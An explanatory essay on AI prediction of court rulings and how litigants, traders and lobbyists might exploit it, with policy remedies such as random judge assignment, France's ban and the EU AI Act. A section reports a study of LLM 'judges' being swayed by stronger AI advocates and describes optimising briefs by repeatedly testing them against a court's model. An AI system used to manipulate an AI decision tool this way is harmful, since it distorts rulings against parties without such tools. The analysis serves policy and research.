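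Researchers usually test Priest and Klein's hypothesis by checking whether plaintiffs win about half the time. But a 50 percent win rate could also come from a mixture of certain winners and certain losers. Stiglitz therefore used the Experience Model's probabilities for the 2024–25 term. The average forecast probability of reversal was 0.65, with many cases a little above 0.5 and very few that looked hopeless for either side. He considers this broad support for the hypothesis, because the Court prefers to take cases it may reverse, which would push the average above one half.

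This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that can't tell cases apart will give them all similar, middling probabilities, so a shortage of extreme forecasts may reflect a weak model rather than close cases. The forecasts also used the oral arguments, which happen after the parties have made most of their settlement decisions. And the test covers one term of a court that picks its own cases. Comparing forecasts for settled and litigated cases in the lower courts, which Stiglitz suggests as a next step, would be much more informative.

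The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, once tried to encourage settlement by making its decisions easier to predict. It began telling parties earlier which three judges would hear their case. Judge Harry Edwards explained that some parties might settle to avoid certain panels, and that the court was "happy to accommodate" them because settlements would reduce its caseload. He also denied that a panel's membership was related to the outcome, although parties who believed this would have had no reason to settle to avoid a panel.

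Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett have studied how algorithmic forecasts affect settlement bargaining, the subject of Niblett's talk *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm* (2025). According to Stiglitz, forecasts in their experiment narrowed the gap between the parties' beliefs. By the formula above, a narrower gap should produce more settlements, though people in an experiment have less to lose than people in court.

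Stronger evidence comes from real cases in Mexico City. Economists gave workers and employers in the city's labour court a personalised prediction of how their case would end. VoxDev, a website on development economics, reports that the predictions came from a machine-learning model of 5,000 past cases and that plaintiffs typically recovered only 20 percent of what they claimed. *Information and bargaining through agents* reports that the predictions nearly doubled the settlement rate and shortened the average case.

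The working-paper version of *Information and Bargaining through Agents* found this effect only when the worker was present to hear the prediction. Giving it to the worker's lawyer alone did not help, perhaps because some lawyers didn't pass it on or gained from a longer case. The predictions were about the case, not a named judge, so the experiment shows the value of predicting outcomes in general.

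### Betting on rulings

Someone with no part in a dispute can also profit from predicting its outcome. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40 percent. If a trader's model estimates the probability at 25 percent, the trader can buy the opposite contract for 60 cents and expect to receive 75 cents on average. The profit depends on being more accurate than other traders, so a model that beats the base rate may still lose money.

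Traders wagered more than $10 million on *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the tariff case that Neal Katyal had prepared for with AI. On the morning of the oral argument, they gave the government about a 40 percent chance of winning. The price of a bet on the government fell as low as 18 cents on Polymarket while its lawyer was still speaking, then settled near 25, and the government went on to lose. The fall fits the Experience Model's dependence on oral argument. It also shows how briefly such information is valuable, because anyone who analysed the transcript that evening would have found it already reflected in the price.

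Legal rulings are also awkward to bet on. The justices may rule for a party on one question and against it on another, or send the case back without deciding the main issue, but a betting contract has to settle as "yes" or "no".

Betting on a correct forecast doesn't harm the parties or change the ruling. The danger comes from people who already know the decision or can influence it. A law clerk who has read a draft opinion could make an almost certain profit. A minister who decides alone could do more harm by choosing whichever decision wins the bet.

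### Arguments aimed at an AI decision tool

Courts and government agencies are considering language models as assistants for legal decisions, and these models also have predictable weaknesses. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much the quality of the advocate affects a model's verdict. They used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had each divided the judges of an appeals court, so competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about the answer.

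Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments between them, covering both sides of every case. Twenty other set-ups, using models of different sizes and with different amounts of reasoning, acted as judges. In each trial a judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. Because each advocate appeared at random on either side, the merits of the cases should have cancelled out. If m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates over n trials, the judge's persuadability is

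|m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials against another, the score is 0.25, because the winner's rate of 0.75 is 0.25 above 0.5.

The advocates' quality affected all twenty judges. The stronger advocate won between 58 and about 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge, averaged over all pairs of advocates. The strongest beat the weakest in 63 percent of trials before the most resistant judge and in more than 90 percent before the least resistant. In the million-dollar example, moving from even odds to these would gain a party between $130,000 and $400,000. The weakest advocate was usually GPT-4o and the strongest was usually GPT-5.1, a newer model, so litigants could lose simply because they used an older model.

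Some of this is desirable, because a judge should respond to a better argument. Suttle and Lillis point out that a low score isn't necessarily good, since a judge that chose at random would look perfectly resistant to persuasion. GPT-5-nano on its minimal reasoning setting had the lowest score between the strongest and weakest advocates, but it may have been unable to tell the arguments apart. The study had no human judges for comparison, so it can't show whether adopting one of these tools would make a court more or less vulnerable to good advocacy.

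An AI tool would be easier to exploit than a human judge in one respect. A lawyer who knows which model a court uses could run it privately, try hundreds of versions of a brief and file the one that wins most often. Lawyers can't test drafts on a human judge this way. This is not currently possible at the US Supreme Court either, because its opinions are not AI-generated, according to Justice Amy Coney Barrett.

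### What the public gains

The same forecasts can help people obey the law. A business that can predict how a court would treat a contract can avoid a dispute, and a tenant who learns that a claim is strong may get a fair offer without a trial. Stiglitz uses predictability to measure how well law guides people. His model was right in 11 of 12 cases about judicial power but 6 of 10 about criminal procedure. He suggests that criminal procedure may depend more on judges' discretion. With so few cases, chance would produce a gap that large in the same direction about one time in ten. He also acknowledges that defendants facing prison may bring unusually speculative claims.

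A predictable ruling may also be poor guidance for citizens. A forecaster may correctly predict a six-to-three ruling because the justices divide along familiar political lines. Citizens then know what will happen from who sits on the Court rather than from the law, and the answer may change with the next appointment.

Predictions can also expose arbitrary treatment. The same figures that would help a plaintiff choose between two judges also revealed the disparities among asylum judges. A court that knows one judge grants 30 percent of similar claims and another grants 70 percent can investigate, offer training or clarify the rule. If it does nothing, a party can still cite the difference on appeal.

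Preparation is also becoming cheaper. A litigant who can't afford a moot court with a panel of former judges can ask a general chatbot for difficult questions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the questions from such models covered most of the issues in a real argument. This is of little use to Katyal's opponents but could greatly help someone who would otherwise prepare alone.

### Unequal access and stalled law

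Whether poorer litigants gain overall depends on what their opponents can buy. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* argues that AI may favour wealthy parties and lawyers who appear before the same court repeatedly. Large firms can spread the cost of a system over many cases, while courts have small budgets and stricter security needs. It also notes that lawyers can learn far more about the justices than the justices can about them. Even Paul Clement, the most experienced advocate it mentions, has argued 124 cases, whereas a justice may hear 70 a year for more than two decades.

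Repeat players have another advantage, which the law professor Marc Galanter described in 1974. An insurer facing a hundred similar claims, unlike a plaintiff with only one, can settle those it expects to lose and take the rest to judgment. If it can predict how each judge will rule, it can settle the cases before judges who are generous to claimants and fight the cases before strict ones. Over time the published rulings will favour insurers, even though they haven't changed any judge's mind.

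Better forecasts may also slow the development of the law. Stiglitz gives the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, had doubted that a majority of the justices would overrule the precedent that allowed segregation. A model trained on the Court's past decisions would probably have predicted that they would not. If plaintiffs drop every case that a model predicts they will lose, courts get fewer chances to reconsider their past decisions.

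Marshall and his colleagues went ahead despite their doubts, as other campaigners would, because they wanted to change the law, not just win damages. The loss is more likely to come from ordinary disputes. Judges develop most law gradually, by explaining why a new case differs from an old one, and a settled case produces no explanation. Stiglitz adds that fewer opinions would eventually leave the models with poorer training data. Their accuracy might then fall, which would send more disputes back to court.

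How serious this becomes depends on which cases stop reaching judges. Priest and Klein's reasoning implies that close cases, where an explanation is most needed, will still reach them. The cases most at risk are those that would have lost in the past but could win now, which a model trained on past decisions is likely to miss.

### Officials who know the forecast

Judges may also feel pressure to follow a prediction. Chief Justice John Roberts said in March 2026 that ruling against a confident forecast might take "a great deal of courage." A judge who rules against the forecast and proves unpopular will look eccentric as well as wrong.

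Justice Sonia Sotomayor drew a different lesson, telling an audience at the University of Alabama that spring, "It shows we're way too predictable," according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*. She worried that she and her colleagues might not be open enough to new ideas. She has some personal reason for concern, since the Experience Model predicted her votes and Ketanji Brown Jackson's most accurately.

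But a judge can be predictable without having a closed mind. A judge who applies clear rules consistently will be easy to forecast, as Hart's account of law suggests. Much of the model's success with Sotomayor also depended on her questions at oral argument, which may show her responding to the case. Her worry is better founded when a forecaster can predict the vote from the parties and the politics before anyone has filed a brief.

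Officials who learn that others are forecasting their decisions could reveal less, for instance by questioning both sides with equal hostility. This would make them harder to predict, but lawyers would lose the chance to answer the officials' real doubts. Officials could also defy the forecast or, as Roberts fears, drift towards it.

These reactions would make accuracy scores misleading. Suppose a model would be right about a judge 80 percent of the time if the judge never saw its forecasts. If the judge defies the forecast in a random tenth of cases, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent. If the judge instead adopts the forecast in a random tenth of cases, accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 82 percent, even though the model is no better at predicting the decisions the judge would have made alone. Researchers could detect this by keeping some forecasts secret and comparing their accuracy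 with that of published ones.

### France's ban on profiling judges

France has gone furthest in restricting predictions about judges. Article 33 of its justice reform law of March 23, 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of "evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting" their actual or supposed professional practices. An individual who violates the ban faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

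The ban followed a dispute over published statistics while France was preparing to put all its court decisions online. In 2016, Michaël Benesty used existing decisions to show how often named administrative judges rejected appeals against deportation. Some judges objected that such figures ignored differences in their cases.

The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld the ban in Decision 2019-778 DC. It accepted that profiling judges could lead people to pressure them or choose courts strategically, in ways that would distort the working of justice. It also rejected the argument that the ban put some litigants at an unfair disadvantage.

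No prosecution under the ban has become widely known, but the ban still affects what people do. Zambrano gave the judges in his study of custody rulings pseudonyms because of it. Researchers can show that French judges differ, but they can't publicly identify them.

The ban leaves parties several ways to exploit predictions. A company can still compare courts without naming judges, and the differences between French courts in custody cases are large enough to exploit. Lawyers can also rely on their memory of a judge. An established local firm knows which judge is strict, while a newcomer can't buy the statistics that would show it. The ban may therefore increase the advantage of repeat players, contrary to what the Council assumed about fairness. It also prevents the public from using the same statistics to expose arbitrary decisions.

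### The EU's rules on manipulation and on AI in courts

The European Union's AI Act regulates some uses of AI, but not predictions about judges as such. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

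An honest argument chosen to suit a particular judge would almost certainly be legal, even if an AI chose it. The judge can examine and reject it. A system that fed an official false information designed to exploit their fears might break the law, but a regulator would have to show the harm.

The Act treats AI as high-risk when judges, or people working on their behalf, use it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Developers must manage these systems' risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and make the systems accurate and robust. Those duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The duties could give regulators a reason to ask for tests like Suttle and Lillis's before a court adopts a tool. Judge analytics sold to lawyers fall outside this category because lawyers, not courts, use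 them.

### What courts can withhold

Courts can make predictions harder to exploit, without regulating anyone, by changing what they reveal and when. When judges are assigned at random, the plaintiff doesn't learn who the judge is until after filing. The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* suggests drawing judges from the whole district, for all cases or for certain types, or having a division's only judge share cases with judges elsewhere.

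Assigning judges at random works only if the plaintiff can't repeat the draw. In the two-judge example, a plaintiff who may drop the case and refile once after drawing the stricter judge has a 75 percent chance of ending up with the more generous one. The expected award rises to $600,000, and the increase is half of what the plaintiff would gain by choosing the judge. Courts can prevent this by sending a refiled case back to the first judge. But the practice of keeping related cases together also gave Albright nearly half of Waco's patent filings after the 2022 order. Courts need to apply it to refilings of the same lawsuit, but not to new lawsuits that are only related to earlier ones.

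Stiglitz proposes that appeals courts change how long before oral argument they name the panel. The D.C. Circuit generally names it about two months before, the Eighth Circuit about one month before, and many others one or two weeks before. The Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits wait until the morning of argument. Late disclosure leaves no time to rewrite a brief for three particular judges or to settle because of who they are. Switching to it requires little more than an administrative decision, but it gives up the settlements that the D.C. Circuit wanted. It also can't help at the Supreme Court, where all nine justices normally hear every case.

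His second proposal is that courts issue more opinions without naming the author, which would leave less data on each judge's reasoning for training models. A stronger version would also hide individual votes by barring judges from publishing dissents. The EU's Court of Justice and France's highest administrative court already work this way, and Germany's constitutional court published no dissents until 1971. Stiglitz acknowledges that this would be a dramatic change for American courts and could affect the decisions themselves.

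The change would also take a long time to work. Justices who have published hundreds of signed opinions can't withdraw them, so the main effect would be on future appointees. It wouldn't make trial judges or asylum judges harder to predict, because they decide alone and their names are on their cases. Hiding votes would also remove information that the public uses to hold judges to account. Where judges' votes are secret, a former clerk who knows how they usually divide becomes more valuable to a law firm.

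The table compares how far each measure would limit the five kinds of exploitation.

| Measure | Choosing the official | Choosing the moment | Choosing the argument | Settling | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Strong within the pool of judges | Strong if the draw can't be repeated | None once the judge is known | None once the judge is known | None |
| French ban | Partial, since parties can still compare courts | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
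| EU AI Act | None | None | Only harmful manipulation | Only harmful manipulation | None |
| Late disclosure of panels | Little, if panels are already random | Strong against withdrawing after seeing the panel | Strong | Strong, but also prevents useful settlements | Partial, until the court names the panel |
| Unsigned opinions and no dissents | Weak, and none for judges who sit alone | Weak | Partial, after many years | Weak | Partial, after many years |

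Random assignment has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. It removes the $200,000 advantage in the example without hiding how judges behave. Researchers can still find and publish differences between judges, and random assignment makes those comparisons more reliable. The plaintiff's outcome still depends on which judge is assigned, and only narrowing the gap between the judges can fix that.

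The measures for courts would do little about lobbying. A company's request to a regulator can't be assigned to a random minister, and legislators can't hide their votes from lobbyists without also hiding them from voters. US lobbyists have to report which chamber of Congress or agency they contacted, but not which members or officials. Requiring them to name the person and file the material they presented would at least let opponents see a tailored argument and answer it.
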